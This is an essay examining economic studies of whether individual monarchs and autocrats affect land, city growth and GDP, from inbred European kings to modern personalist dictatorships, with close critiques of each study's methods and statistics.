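They also used yearly estimates of national income for six of the states. An increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's ability raised annual growth in income per person by about 0.2 percentage points, roughly doubling the very slow growth of the period. They regard this result as exploratory because income figures for the Middle Ages involve a lot of guesswork.

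### Whether inbreeding is a fair lottery

The middle column of the table doesn't depend on opinions about rulers, and its results for land and cities don't depend on opinions of any kind. But it would be misleading if inbreeding tended to occur alongside some other cause of decline. For example, a royal family in trouble might have married a daughter to her cousin to keep its lands together. Their child would have been inbred and would have inherited a failing state, but the child's ability would have had nothing to do with the failure.

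To check for this, Ottinger and Voigtländer separated the inbreeding that came from the parents' own close relationship from the hidden part that came from further back in the family tree. The parents may have had political reasons to marry, but they had little control over whom their great-grandparents had married. When the researchers used only the hidden part, the estimated effects were about as large as before, or larger. A state's earlier performance did not predict the next ruler's ability either. The results also held when they compared rulers of different states who reigned at the same time, which guards against the possibility that inbreeding and decline both happened to increase over the centuries.

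The right-hand column depends on a stronger assumption, probably not entirely true, that inbreeding affected the state only through the ruler's intellect. Inbred kings may also have been sickly or unstable, and Carlos II's failure to produce an heir led to a war over who should succeed him. Ottinger and Voigtländer found no sign that height, strength, length of life or number of children explained the results, but temperament did seem to matter somewhat. They tentatively estimate that about three-quarters of the effect came from differences in intellect.

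Woods was a eugenicist who believed that marriages among successful dynasties produced superior rulers, so he would have been inclined to rate inbred kings too generously. Ottinger and Voigtländer correctly point out that this bias would make it harder to find that inbred rulers were less able. But if it made the link between inbreeding and ability look weaker than it was, it also exaggerated the estimated effect of ability, which is calculated by dividing by that link. If the true link were 0.4 instead of about 0.3, the effect on land would be about 12 per cent, not 16.

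Other people often judge the same rulers differently from Woods. In Ottinger and Voigtländer's *Supplement to History's Masters*, a research assistant graded 171 of the rulers from encyclopedias, without consulting Woods. The assistant's grade matched Woods's in 98 cases and was the opposite in 20. When Ottinger and Voigtländer used their own grades for both rulers and states, the simple link between the two fell from 0.62 to 0.46, which is still substantial. Woods also had some peculiar rules, such as giving the lowest mark for ability to every period without a monarch, including Oliver Cromwell's rule in England, reasoning that the missing monarch must have been weak. The inbreeding results leave such periods out.

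### Kings with parliaments

If a ruler's ability matters because the ruler has power, it should matter less where others can refuse to cooperate. Ottinger and Voigtländer rated the limits on each monarch using Polity's scale from 1 to 7, and counted a monarch as constrained if the score averaged above 4 between ten and five years before the reign began. Because these scores came from before the reign, they did not depend on how the monarch behaved.

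One standard deviation more ability in an unconstrained ruler increased the state's land by about 14 per cent and its urban population by about 16 per cent. For constrained rulers, the estimated effects were slightly negative and not clearly different from zero. Similarly, in England, monarchs' ability was correlated with the state's performance before 1600 but not afterwards, when Parliament was gaining power.

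That agrees with what Jones and Olken found for modern autocrats, using a completely different method. But only about 5 per cent of the reigns, 16 or 17 in all, count as constrained, and not all of those rulers have known family trees. Ottinger and Voigtländer got a similar result from a cruder measure, the number of times parliaments met per century. So parliaments probably did protect countries from incapable kings, though "no effect" is too precise a conclusion from so few reigns. If they did, they also limited what a very capable king could achieve.

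### Able rulers and good ones

An able ruler could do a great deal of harm. When success is measured by land area, conquest counts as success, whatever the conquered people thought of it. Under Maria Theresa, who ruled from 1740 to 1780, Austria lost Silesia to Prussia but took territory from Poland. Its area grew by 7 per cent overall, so her part in the partition of Poland counts in her favour.

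The figures for cities have the same problem. Able rulers ended their reigns with more city-dwellers mainly because they had acquired more cities. On average, the cities they already had did not grow faster. Ottinger and Voigtländer suggest that strong rulers may have helped trade but also stopped towns from becoming independent.

Able rulers did better on some of the other measures. They were less likely to be involved in foreign wars, and won more of their battles when they did fight. They also got higher grades, based on Woods's text and on encyclopedias, for law and order and for their people's living conditions. A clever king could have done all this without caring about his subjects, since intelligence would also help Olson's stationary bandit.

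Woods said he had left moral qualities out of his grades for intellect as far as possible, but his notes suggest he didn't always manage it. He described Carlos III as "just, and sincere", and Peter III of Russia as weak, dissolute and violent. Historians have since revised their opinion of Peter. If Woods marked decent kings up and vicious ones down, some of the apparent effect of intelligence may be an effect of character, but nobody can tell from a single grade how much.

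### Rulers who did not seek power

Most hereditary monarchs got power by birth, whereas most dictators got it by wanting it more than their rivals did. Monarchs are therefore closer to a random sample of people than dictators are.

Hereditary rule did not give power to people entirely at random. Of the 293 reigns for which Ottinger and Voigtländer could code how the ruler came to power, 77 per cent were hereditary successions. About a fifth of all the reigns in their sample were regencies, in which somebody else governed, usually for a child. The heirs had also grown up at court, expecting to rule and surrounded by people who wanted favours from them. They were descended from people who had won power, often by force, and may have inherited some of the traits that helped their ancestors win it.

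Hereditary rulers also have the incentive Olson described, to look after a country they expect to leave to their children. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017, as described by Ottinger and Voigtländer) found that where limits on the ruler were weak, growth since 1875 has been higher under hereditary leaders than under others. They attribute this to hereditary leaders' longer time horizons. So if kings governed better than dictators, the reason could be this incentive rather than better character.

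An accident of birth could also affect whether a country went to war. The sex of a monarch's first-born child was a matter of chance, and it affected whether the next ruler was a queen. Dube and Harish (2020), also cited by Ottinger and Voigtländer, used this variation and found that wars were more common under queens. Queens may have been more willing to fight, or neighbouring kings may have thought them easier to attack. It would be hard to tell from a count of wars whether a ruler was warlike or unlucky enough to be attacked.

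Woods judged that the state did clearly well in 143 of the 339 reigns and clearly badly in 104. These numbers are less discouraging than Acton's verdict that great men are almost always bad men, but the two are hard to compare because Woods was judging the strength and prosperity of the state, not the ruler's crimes. He was also comparing reigns with one another, so some would have come out well even if all the kings had been bad.

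### Woods's grades for virtue

Woods graded royal morals directly in an earlier book, *Mental and Moral Heredity in Royalty* (1906). According to *An "American Galton"* (McCann and Fiorito, 2025), he used biographical dictionaries and other records to rate 832 members of European royal families out of ten for intellect and, separately, for morals. He included everyone in a family about whom he could find anything. This was an improvement on Francis Galton, the English founder of eugenics, whom Woods accused of selecting cases that suited his theory.

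He used the grades to argue that character runs in families. In an earlier version of the work in Popular Science Monthly, he wrote that royals with high moral grades had about three times as many relatives of their own kind as the bad characters did. He thought that Spain, France and Russia had produced most of the "degenerates". He estimated that heredity accounted for more than half of a person's morals.

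The conclusion does not follow from the grades. Woods admitted that the worst royals had grown up in the worst courts, so a cruel prince might have inherited his father's nature or copied his behaviour. The statistician Udny Yule, who otherwise praised the book, called Woods's view that environment was unimportant "extreme and untenable". Woods also had a stake in the result, because he hoped that settling how much heredity mattered would guide policy on matters such as race and self-government for the Philippines.

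The grades are even less help in working out how many hereditary rulers were good people. A five out of ten means that someone was about as virtuous as other royals, and such a person may still have had people murdered. Grades will form a bell curve whenever a grader gives middling marks to typical members of a group, however good or bad the group is, so the rough bell curve that Woods took as a sign of correct grading doesn't show how good the royals were. His use of words like "dissolute" also suggests that a king could lose marks for his private life as well as for what he did to his subjects.

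Later graders have checked the marks for intellect more than those for morals. In the 1930s the psychologist Edward Thorndike had assistants regrade more than 300 of the royals on both. Ottinger and Voigtländer report that different graders' marks for intellect agreed closely, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. However, Thorndike's main assistant had read the same six biographical dictionaries as Woods, so some of this agreement may only show that both understood what they read.

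The 832 royals could still help answer a question Woods did not ask, whether power made kings worse, because many of them never ruled. A king's younger brother had the same parents and much the same upbringing but not the power, so comparing the two might show its effect. However, a brother with a clean record might have been just as ready to kill his rivals and never had the chance.

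## Statistical searches for good autocrats

The study of sudden deaths left open whether any autocrat had raised growth. Economists have therefore looked for good autocrats in the ordinary growth record, which covers hundreds of rulers, although these rulers did not gain or lose power at random.

### Counting rulers with unusual growth

Rizio and Skali combined the Archigos list of rulers with Polity scores and national income estimates for 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They counted a leader as an autocrat if the country's Polity score averaged below 6 during that leader's time in office, which gave them 617 autocrats and 651 democrats. This broad definition includes leaders of partly democratic countries. It also groups rulers whom nobody could remove with rulers whom a party could dismiss, although Blattman and colleagues found that growth differs between the two.

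Income per person grew by an average of 2.0 per cent a year under the democrats and 1.1 per cent under the autocrats. The autocrats' average could combine a group of brilliant leaders with many poor ones, so Rizio and Skali ranked all 1,268 leaders by growth and divided them into fifths.

| Growth while in office | Democrats | Autocrats |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest fifth | 90 | 164 |
| Second fifth | 123 | 130 |
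| Middle fifth | 147 | 107 |
| Fourth fifth | 152 | 102 |
| Fastest fifth | 139 | 114 |

Autocrats are overrepresented only at the slow end of the table. They would be overrepresented at both ends if autocracy simply made very good and very bad results more likely. Still, 114 autocrats, nearly one in five, were in the fastest fifth, though some of them were presumably just lucky.

Rizio and Skali compared growth under each autocrat with average growth in democracies. They called a ruler growth-positive if growth was far above that average, and growth-negative if it was equally far below. They set the cutoffs so that, if rulers made no difference, luck alone would put about 2.5 per cent of them in each group.

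The test covered 661 autocrats, slightly more than the ranking did. Rizio and Skali classed roughly 22 of them (3.3 per cent) as growth-positive and 45 (6.8 per cent) as growth-negative, where luck alone would produce 16 or 17 of each. Luck would produce a surplus of about five growth-positive rulers fairly often (p = 0.24), but hardly ever a surplus of 28 growth-negative ones. They repeated the count in dozens of ways, for example by leaving out short reigns or a ruler's first two years. Growth-positive autocrats were not more common than expected from luck in any of the 68 versions, by the usual 5 per cent standard. They conclude that belief in benevolent autocrats is "fundamentally misguided".

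### How many good rulers the test would miss

The 3.3 per cent figure is the share of autocrats whose growth stood out from the noise. Most rulers who were good for growth would not stand out, so the figure does not measure how many there were.

Suppose a country's growth varies by about 5 percentage points from year to year for reasons unrelated to its ruler. Over nine years, the average length of an autocrat's rule, the uncertainty in the average is 5/√9, or about 1.7 points. To count as growth-positive, a ruler has to beat the benchmark by nearly twice that, about 3.3 points a year. A ruler who truly adds 1.5 points therefore needs luck to supply the other 1.8, which happens only about 14 per cent of the time. The same calculation for other rulers gives these chances of detection:

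| Years in power | Ruler adds 1.5 points a year | Ruler adds 3 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 22% |
| 9 | 14% | 44% |
| 30 | 38% | 91% |

The test would miss most rulers who raised annual economic growth by 1.5 percentage points, even if they ruled for thirty years. That is about the size of the leader effect that Jones and Olken found.

If one autocrat in ten raised annual growth by 1.5 percentage points for nine years and the rest made no difference, the test would pick out about 10 of the 66 good ones in a sample of 661, along with about 15 others who had been lucky. It would then classify 3.7 per cent of the sample as growth-positive, close to the 3.3 per cent that Rizio and Skali found. Their result is therefore compatible with dozens of good autocrats, and most of those classified as growth-positive could just have been lucky.

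Rizio and Skali call their count an upper bound on the number of benevolent autocrats, because some of the rulers who raised growth will have done so out of self-interest. This assumes that the test identified every ruler who raised growth.

A similar problem affects their finding that no autocrat was significantly better than democratic leaders at avoiding recessions deeper than 2 per cent. If democracies avoid such recessions in nine years out of ten, an autocrat with a perfect record over nine years would beat them by only 10 percentage points, which is too small a difference to be statistically significant.

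### Whether a slow average explains the bad rulers

The surplus of growth-negative autocrats looks like the firmer finding, but it depends on the benchmark. Autocracies in this test grew about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than democracies, so a typical autocrat starts that far behind.

Suppose all autocrats were equally good but their countries grew 0.8 points more slowly, whether because of autocracy itself or geography. With nine-year reigns and 5 points of yearly noise, 6.9 per cent of the rulers would count as growth-negative and 0.7 per cent as growth-positive. Rizio and Skali found almost exactly that share of growth-negative rulers. Slower average growth is therefore enough to explain the surplus of growth-negative rulers, even if none was worse than the rest.

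The same calculation makes the growth-positive rulers look more interesting, since 3.3 per cent is well over four times 0.7 per cent. Some autocrats may have been much better than others. But Rizio and Skali's test assumes that growth is equally erratic in every country, which can inflate both counts. If growth varied by 3 points a year in half the countries and by 7 in the other half, luck in the more erratic half would make 3.3 per cent of all rulers growth-positive, even if rulers made no difference and autocracies grew as fast as democracies.

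Most of the paper's extra checks do not address autocracies' slower average growth. For example, autocracies still trail by about 0.9 points after adjusting for world recessions or the price of oil. Three checks are more relevant.

One analysis covers only full autocracies, with Polity scores of -6 or lower, and compares their rulers with everyone else. These 277 rulers are the closest in the data to unchecked ones. Growth under them was only about 0.5 points below the benchmark, which was not a statistically significant gap. About 4.7 per cent were growth-positive and 5.8 per cent growth-negative, or roughly 13 rulers against 16, so the asymmetry between the two almost disappears in this group.

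Another check gives each country its own growth trend, so that rulers of a slow-growing country do not all look bad. The results support Rizio and Skali, with 1.8 per cent of autocrats classed as growth-positive and 7.7 per cent as growth-negative. But the average effect of an autocrat in this version is printed as −0.699, which would mean that autocrats lower growth by 70 percentage points a year. Either the number is a misprint or the trends have distorted the estimates.

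The third check compares each country's growth before and after the ruler took power. For the rulers they had labelled growth-positive or growth-negative, Rizio and Skali subtracted each country's average growth and worldwide ups and downs, then looked for a sudden change in growth when the ruler took over. They used windows of five and ten years on either side.

When growth-negative rulers took over, growth fell by 6.5 to 10 points a year, a statistically significant drop in all but one of twelve versions of the analysis. When growth-positive rulers took over, growth rose by about 3 to 6 points, but the rise was never significant. Rizio and Skali conclude that the successful autocrats mostly "ride the wave" of growth that began before they took power.

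This is too strong a conclusion to draw from a failure to find an effect. A rise of 3 to 6 points would be enormous if it were real, but it was not significant because the standard errors were roughly 3 to 5 points. With errors that large, the study had a good chance of detecting a true rise only if it was at least 8 points a year. Rizio and Skali calculate that their test was more than 96 per cent likely to find a real effect, but that can't be true of any effect a ruler could plausibly have.

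The fall in growth under growth-negative rulers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Rizio and Skali chose these rulers for the terrible growth while they were in power. Even if no ruler ever affected growth, the 45 with the worst luck would usually have followed periods of more normal growth, so growth would seem to collapse when they took over.

Even allowing for all this, countries grew more slowly on average under autocrats, by nearly a percentage point a year. It is much less clear whether particular autocrats were to blame.

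### Rating rulers like schoolteachers

A test that sorts rulers into unusual and not unusual loses a lot of information. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) instead estimates each leader's effect, with a margin of error, using a method that education researchers developed for rating teachers. A class may get excellent marks because of its teacher or because of its pupils. Researchers therefore use shrinkage, which moves each teacher's rating towards the average, and moves it further when they have data from fewer classes.

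Easterly and Pennings applied it to growth between 1951 and 2014. They began by subtracting the average growth of the country's region in each year, so that a leader gets no credit for a boom that the neighbours also enjoyed. They then averaged what was left over the leader's time in office (g) and over the time of the country's other leaders (h). Their estimate of the leader's effect is

ψ(g − γh).

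The number γ determines how much of h to subtract as the country's normal performance. The number ψ determines how much of the remainder to credit to the leader. Both lie between 0 and 1, and ψ is given by

ψ = L² / (L² + C²(1 − γ) + E²/T),

where L is the standard deviation of leader effects, C is the standard deviation of lasting differences between countries, E is the yearly noise and T is the number of years in office. A long reign or a calm economy makes ψ larger. For countries that were not established democracies, Easterly and Pennings estimated L at 1.35 points, C at 0.72 and E at 5.0.

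Take an autocrat who ruled for nine years while the country grew at 5 per cent and its region at 2 per cent, so that g is 3. The country's other rulers beat the region by 1 point, so h is 1. If there were eight of them over fifty years, γ is about 0.4. Then

ψ = 1.82 / (1.82 + 0.31 + 2.78) ≈ 0.37,

and the estimated effect is 0.37 × (3 − 0.4), or about 1 point a year. The headline growth rate of 5 per cent has shrunk to a personal contribution of 1 point. Even that is uncertain, because the true effect could easily be anywhere from −1.1 to +3.1. There is roughly a four in five chance that this ruler was better than average for growth, which is useful to know but far from proof. To be confident, one would need to see the country beat its region by about 6 points a year for the whole nine years.

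Across all the leaders, an extra percentage point of average growth raised a leader's estimated effect by only 0.17 points, so the raw figures needed to shrink about sixfold. Easterly and Pennings also simulated growth in imaginary countries, where they knew each leader's true effect. Judging leaders by their average growth gave a typical error of 3.2 points, more than double the 1.5 points from assuming that all leaders were identical. Their own method had the smallest error, but only slightly, at 1.3 points.

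They rated 646 leaders who had served at least three years. Only 44 of them, about 7 per cent, had an effect on growth that was clearly different from zero, and it was positive for 26 and negative for 18. Leaders of established democracies made up 27 per cent of the sample and 36 per cent of the 44, so autocrats were no more likely to stand out. The estimated leader effect was somewhat larger outside the established democracies (1.35 points against 1.04), but the yearly noise there was nearly twice as large.

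The other 93 per cent were not necessarily mediocre, because noise can hide a leader's effect. In a simulation with yearly noise of 1 point instead of 5, about 40 per cent of leaders stood out.

### Seretse Khama and the rest of the list

Seretse Khama, who led Botswana from independence in 1966 until his death in 1980, had the highest rating. Income per person grew by an average of 9.6 per cent a year under him. Shrinkage reduces this to a leader effect of 3.25 percentage points, plus or minus about 2.

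Khama was an elected president whose party won the election before independence and every later one in his lifetime. Easterly and Pennings counted him among the leaders of non-democracies only because they sorted countries by their average Polity score over the whole period, and Botswana's average was below their cut-off of 7.5. The best growth record outside the established democracies therefore belongs to a leader who had to face voters, so it is weak evidence for the benefits of unchecked rule.

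It is also hard to tell how much of the growth Khama caused. Botswana began mining diamonds on a large scale in the early 1970s, and the method cannot adjust for a windfall that only one country received. Khama's successor, Quett Masire, is also on the list, with an effect of 2.2 points. Easterly and Pennings quote earlier research that credits both Botswana's institutions and farsighted decisions by its first leaders.

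Other countries appear more than once too. Four of the 26 good leaders are Japanese prime ministers from the post-war boom, and South Korea and Taiwan have two each. These countries may have had a run of excellent leaders, but a boom that outlasts one leader also makes the next one look good. The method also assumes that each leader's quality is unrelated to the last one's.

Some famous autocrats pass the test. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore has an estimated effect of 2.1 points, Park Chung Hee of South Korea 1.8 and Chiang Kai-shek of Taiwan 1.3. Emílio Médici, who led Brazil's military government in the early 1970s, has an estimated effect of 2.4, though many people credit his finance minister for the boom of those years. Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea also scores 2.4, although his troops killed protesters in Gwangju in 1980.

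Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms, ranks only 186th, partly because China's growth was erratic and partly because China also grew quickly under most of its other leaders. If his reforms caused the growth under his successors, that growth lowered his own ranking. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that they probably give too little credit to leaders who changed their countries permanently.

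The list of bad leaders includes Idi Amin of Uganda and Mobutu, as one would expect. Raoul Cédras, a general who overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991, ranks last. Foreign governments responded to the coup with trade sanctions, and the economy shrank by 7, 8 and then 15 per cent. Cédras was responsible for the coup, but his economic policies may have had little to do with the collapse. The list also includes Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon, partly because the method compares the United States with Europe, which was growing unusually fast at the time.

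The results also depend on the data. With an older set of growth figures, the share of leaders who stood out fell from about 7 per cent to 3.7 per cent, and the leaders themselves often differed between sources.

### Why the two searches disagree

Rizio and Skali found that autocrats can do harm but saw no sign that they do good. Easterly and Pennings, by contrast, identified 15 good leaders and 13 bad ones outside the established democracies.

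The main reason is that they compared rulers with different things. Rizio and Skali used growth in democracies as the benchmark, so if a country grows slowly under every autocrat, all of them count as bad rulers. Easterly and Pennings compared leaders with their region and with other leaders of the same country. If autocracy slows a country's growth no matter who is in charge, they attribute this to its institutions rather than its rulers. Their method assumes that leader effects average zero, so it could not show that autocrats are bad on average.

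Deciding whether a country should have an unchecked ruler at all requires comparing autocrats with democracies. If the country will have an unchecked ruler anyway and the only choice is who it should be, comparing autocrats with each other is more useful.

The two studies also set very different standards of proof. In the example of the nine-year autocrat, a ruler who had no effect would have about one chance in 800 of making either of Easterly and Pennings's lists. The equivalent figure for Rizio and Skali's test is one in 20. Easterly and Pennings's lists should therefore contain fewer rulers who were merely lucky or unlucky, but they leave out even more of those who made a difference.

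Rizio and Skali cite a 2017 draft by Easterly and Pennings as concluding that leaders are unimportant for growth. In the 2020 version, Easterly and Pennings instead claim that leaders do matter, but that one can rarely tell which ones from growth figures.

### Shuffling the order of rulers

Easterly and Pennings assumed that leaders matter. Berry and Fowler tested this assumption in *Leadership or luck?* (2021), using data on all kinds of leaders, not only those who died in office.

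Their idea is that if leaders matter, changes in growth should line up with changes of leader. Suppose a country grew by 5 per cent a year for ten years under one ruler, then by 1 per cent a year for five years under the next. Knowing who was in power explains the change in growth perfectly. If the five-year ruler had come first and growth in each year had stayed the same, the ten-year ruler would have presided over five good years and five bad ones, and knowing who was in power would explain much less. But if growth had changed at another time, for reasons unrelated to either ruler, the real order would have no particular advantage over the false one in explaining it.

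Berry and Fowler measured how much of the variation in growth was attributable to whoever was in office. They then shuffled the order of leaders within each country a thousand times, keeping each term the same length, and repeated the measurement. Between 1876 and 2010, the real order explained 27.5 per cent of the variation. The shuffled orders explained 24.4 per cent on average, which illustrates how easily leaders can get credit for things they did not do, but only three of the thousand explained more than the real order.

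| Countries | Real order explains | Shuffled orders explain | Chance of this result if leaders don't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always autocratic (29) | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| Changed between the two (89) | 27.8% | 24.0% | 0.6% |
| Always democratic (35) | 38.9% | 39.1% | 50.6% |

This agrees with Jones and Olken that it matters who leads an autocracy, while there is little sign that it matters who leads a democracy. The evidence for countries that were always autocratic is borderline, but there are few such countries. Berry and Fowler point out that democracies might show no effect because elections produce leaders of similar quality, in which case replacing an elected leader with a random person could still do damage.

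An unexpected death may disrupt the economy for a while even if the old and new leaders are equally good, and this disruption could look like a leader effect in Jones and Olken's study of sudden deaths. Berry and Fowler's simulations indicate that such disruption has little influence on their own test and, if anything, makes it more conservative.

Their test could still go wrong if growth affects who stays in power, but they found that this effect was small. In the autocracies, about 5.5 per cent of leaders left office each year, and an unusually good year for growth reduced the chance of leaving the next year by only 0.6 percentage points. When they simulated leaders who had no effect on growth but whose chance of losing office depended on it in this way, the test rarely found an effect.

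Berry and Fowler estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 points to annual growth, or about 2 points in an autocracy. They note that this nearly matches Jones and Olken's estimate. The match may be a coincidence, because they seem to have multiplied the share of variation due to leaders, 24 per cent, by the 6-point standard deviation of growth. If this figure is a share of the variance, they should have used its square root, which gives almost 3 points.

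Neither the study of sudden deaths nor the shuffling test can identify the good autocrats. *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context* (Smith and Gray, 2021) adapts the shuffling test to pre-modern records, so historians could also use it on rulers who lived long before modern growth statistics.

### False growth figures

All of these studies rely on growth figures that governments largely compiled themselves, and an autocrat has a reason and the power to exaggerate them. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of research on the subject, the Soviet government executed officials who ran the 1937 census because it disliked their results.

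*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) uses satellite measurements of light at night to test whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth. A growing economy usually gets brighter, because people build and light houses, roads and factories, and governments can't easily fake the satellite measurements. Martinez compared light with official growth in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. From this difference, Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a government whose economy grew by 2 per cent would report 2.7 per cent.

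The gap remained when Martinez allowed for many differences between economies that could explain it without any lying. Autocracies might, for example, have more of the industries that produce a lot of income for the same amount of light. In Martinez's 2018 draft, the gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate: in years of low growth, before elections and after a country had stopped qualifying for foreign aid. Differences in how economies use light would have no obvious reason to follow that pattern.

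Democracies are not entirely honest about growth either. In a 2019 working paper, Chan and co-authors used night-time light to look for false reporting by democratic governments. They found that overstating growth by about 1 per cent was followed by a 0.5 per cent rise in the share of voters intending to support the government. If democracies exaggerate too, Martinez has measured how much more autocracies exaggerate, and true growth would be lower than reported in both.

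Correcting for exaggerated growth figures would make the average autocrat look worse. If all the autocracies in Rizio and Skali's data had exaggerated their growth by 35 per cent, their average would fall from 1.1 to about 0.8 per cent a year, while the average for democracies would stay at 2.0. This estimate is rough because Martinez studied two recent decades, and many of Rizio and Skali's figures for earlier periods come from historians' reconstructions.

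The effect of exaggerated statistics on individual rulers' rankings is harder to predict. Easterly and Pennings compare each ruler with other leaders of the same country, which removes some of the exaggeration if they all lied to a similar extent. But a ruler who lied much more than the others would still rise in the ranking. If dishonest rulers exaggerate most, a search of official statistics for good autocrats will tend to favour dishonest ones.

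## One-person rule compared with other dictatorships

Both searches for good autocrats mixed rulers whom nobody could dismiss with leaders who answered to a party or an army. Trusting one person with decisive power would resemble the first kind, personalist rule, much more than autocracy in general, so a fairer comparison separates the two kinds.

Blattman and colleagues compared economic growth in 176 countries between 1961 and 2010. Growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent under personalist rule. The gap matters because a country that grows one percentage point faster for fifty years ends up 64 per cent richer. However, growth varied enormously within each group.

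Their examples of institutionalised autocracy include Mexico and Singapore under their long-dominant parties. Saddam Hussein's Iraq is an example of personalist rule. A personalist regime need not be unusually repressive. Hugo Chávez concentrated power in his own hands while Venezuela was still partly democratic. The Soviet Union after Stalin, by contrast, was a harsh autocracy run by a party.

### Estimating the cost of personal rule

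The averages could mislead if personalist rulers tend to take over countries that were already doing badly. Blattman and colleagues therefore used a model in which a country's income per person this year equals

aA + pP + (income in the last four years) + (country) + (year).

Income is in logarithms, so small differences are roughly percentages. A is 1 for any autocracy and 0 for a democracy, and P is 1 only under personalist rule. The coefficient a therefore compares institutionalised autocracy with democracy, and p is the extra effect of personalist rule. The country term removes lasting differences between countries, such as geography, and the year term removes the effects of world recessions. The equation includes past income because regimes often change during slumps, and an ordinary recovery would otherwise look like an effect of the new regime.

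In their leading version, a is close to zero and p is about −1 per cent. A country that moved from democracy to personalist rule was about 1 per cent poorer in the first year than it would otherwise have been (margin of error 0.4 to 1.6 per cent). The loss grows because low income in one year holds down income in the next. If it grows at the rate other economists have estimated for democracy and autocracy, the country would be nearly a fifth poorer after 25 years.

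This estimate depends on few events. The data contain 34 moves from democracy to personalist rule and 56 in the opposite direction, and the model assumes that the two kinds of move have equal and opposite effects. Much of the evidence that acquiring a personalist ruler does harm therefore comes from what happened when countries got rid of one. There were only 26 direct moves between democracy and institutionalised autocracy, so the finding that these two perform equally well is imprecise, and either could be ahead by more than half a per cent in the first year.

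The estimate measures cause and effect only if, among countries with the same recent income and the same long-run level of prosperity, those about to change regime are not already heading for better or worse times than the others. This assumption is called sequential exogeneity. It would fail if, for example, a general learned that the country's main copper mine was nearly exhausted and seized power while there was still money to take. Income would fall the next year because of the mine, but the model would count the fall as an effect of the coup. If income had fallen before the coup, the model would have adjusted for it.

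The method comes from Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues' *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019). They call the assumption behind it "strong" but not implausible. They found that countries that became democratic were about 20 per cent richer after 25 years than they would have been otherwise. They got a similar result when they used waves of democratisation in the surrounding region to predict which countries would become democratic. This helps with the problem of the copper mine, because a revolution in a neighbouring country doesn't depend on the mine. Blattman and colleagues have no comparable check for personalist rule.

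Later work suggests that the gain from democracy is smaller. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let the effect differ between countries and found an average gain of about 10 per cent. Blattman and colleagues' results imply that most of the gain, whatever its size, may come from escaping personal rule rather than autocracy in general.

### Six measures that disagree

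The results depend heavily on which autocracies researchers count as personalist. Blattman and colleagues tried six measures of personalism. They paired one of them, by the political scientists Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Lawrence Sumner, with two different lists of democracies, which makes seven versions of the analysis. The table gives the estimated difference in income in the first year of personalist rule.

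| What the measure looks at | Against institutionalised autocracy | Against democracy | Clear penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler's hold on offices and freedom from party and army (Gandhi and Sumner) | −1.0% | −1.0% | Yes |
| The same, with another list of democracies | −1.1% | −1.2% | Yes |
| Type of regime: personalist, military, party or monarchy | −0.6% | −0.2% | No |
| Ruler's control of the party, army and security forces | +0.1% | +0.1% | No |
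| Polity's rating of limits on the executive | +0.1% | +0.1% | No |
| V-Dem's ratings of courts, legislature and other checks | +0.2% | 0.0% | No |
| Branches of government able to veto a policy | −0.9% | −0.9% | Yes |

Only three of the seven versions show a clear penalty, and two of those use the same measure of personalism. In the other four, the estimates comparing personalist rule with democracy are precise enough that their margins of error exclude a loss as large as 1 per cent.

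The sources disagree partly because they cover different countries. When Blattman and colleagues applied Gandhi and Sumner's measure only to the countries and years that Polity rates, personalist regimes' loss compared with democracy halved, to about 0.5 per cent. Personalist regimes were still about 1 per cent behind institutionalised autocracies. The gap between the two kinds of autocracy therefore looks more robust than the one between personalist rule and democracy, at least on this measure.

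The larger problem is that the six measures often pick out different regimes. Among autocracies, the correlations between them range from 0.12 to 0.46 and are mostly around 0.2, so a regime's score on one measure is little help in predicting its score on another. By contrast, measures of whether a country is an autocracy at all correlate at 0.73 to 0.92.

Measures of personalist rule generally classify Pinochet's Chile as personalist, even though his fellow commanders stopped him from overturning the plebiscite. They differ on Iran, under both the Shah and the ayatollahs, and on China under Mao. China's economy grew much more slowly under Mao than after his death, so the choice of measure determines whether that slow growth counts against personal rule or party rule.

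None of the six measures is obviously the right one. Gandhi and Sumner use concrete facts, such as how many posts the ruler holds and whether close relatives hold office. The measure based on vetoes classes about three-quarters of all autocracies as personalist, which is far too many for a study of one-person rule. Polity's lowest rating, the closest of the six to near-unchecked power, shows no penalty. But Polity does not rate some countries while their governments are collapsing, and those may be the worst years of personalist rule.

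Changing the income data doesn't settle the matter either. When Blattman and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven other sets of income data, the measure based on types of regime usually did show a significant penalty for personalist regimes. With V-Dem's ratings, however, personalist regimes did better than institutionalised ones, significantly so in three of the seven. The researchers found no consistent sign that personalist regimes misreport income more than other autocracies.

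### Parties, parliaments and half-democracies

In *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, Knutsen (2018) used data on more than 180 states, some of it going back to 1789, and found that economies grew faster under single-party autocracies than under personalist regimes and monarchies. Growth also tended to be faster in autocracies with better organised parties.

But Knutsen found no such advantage for autocracies with stronger legislatures or, contrary to selectorate theory, for those whose rulers relied on a larger group of supporters. If the advantage came from limiting the ruler, a strong legislature should help too. A party might instead help because its members expect it to outlast the current leader, so they have reason to care what condition the country will be in when their own turn to rule comes.

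Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026), in *The Political U*, divide regimes differently, separating full autocracies from hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features. They extended Acemoglu and colleagues' method to 2024 and found that hybrids were about 20 per cent poorer than either full autocracies or democracies. Personalist regimes might do badly because many of them are hybrids, but when Blattman and colleagues checked for that, the penalty on Gandhi and Sumner's measure mostly survived. Still, the two teams used nearly the same method and attributed the economic penalty of autocracy to different groups of countries.

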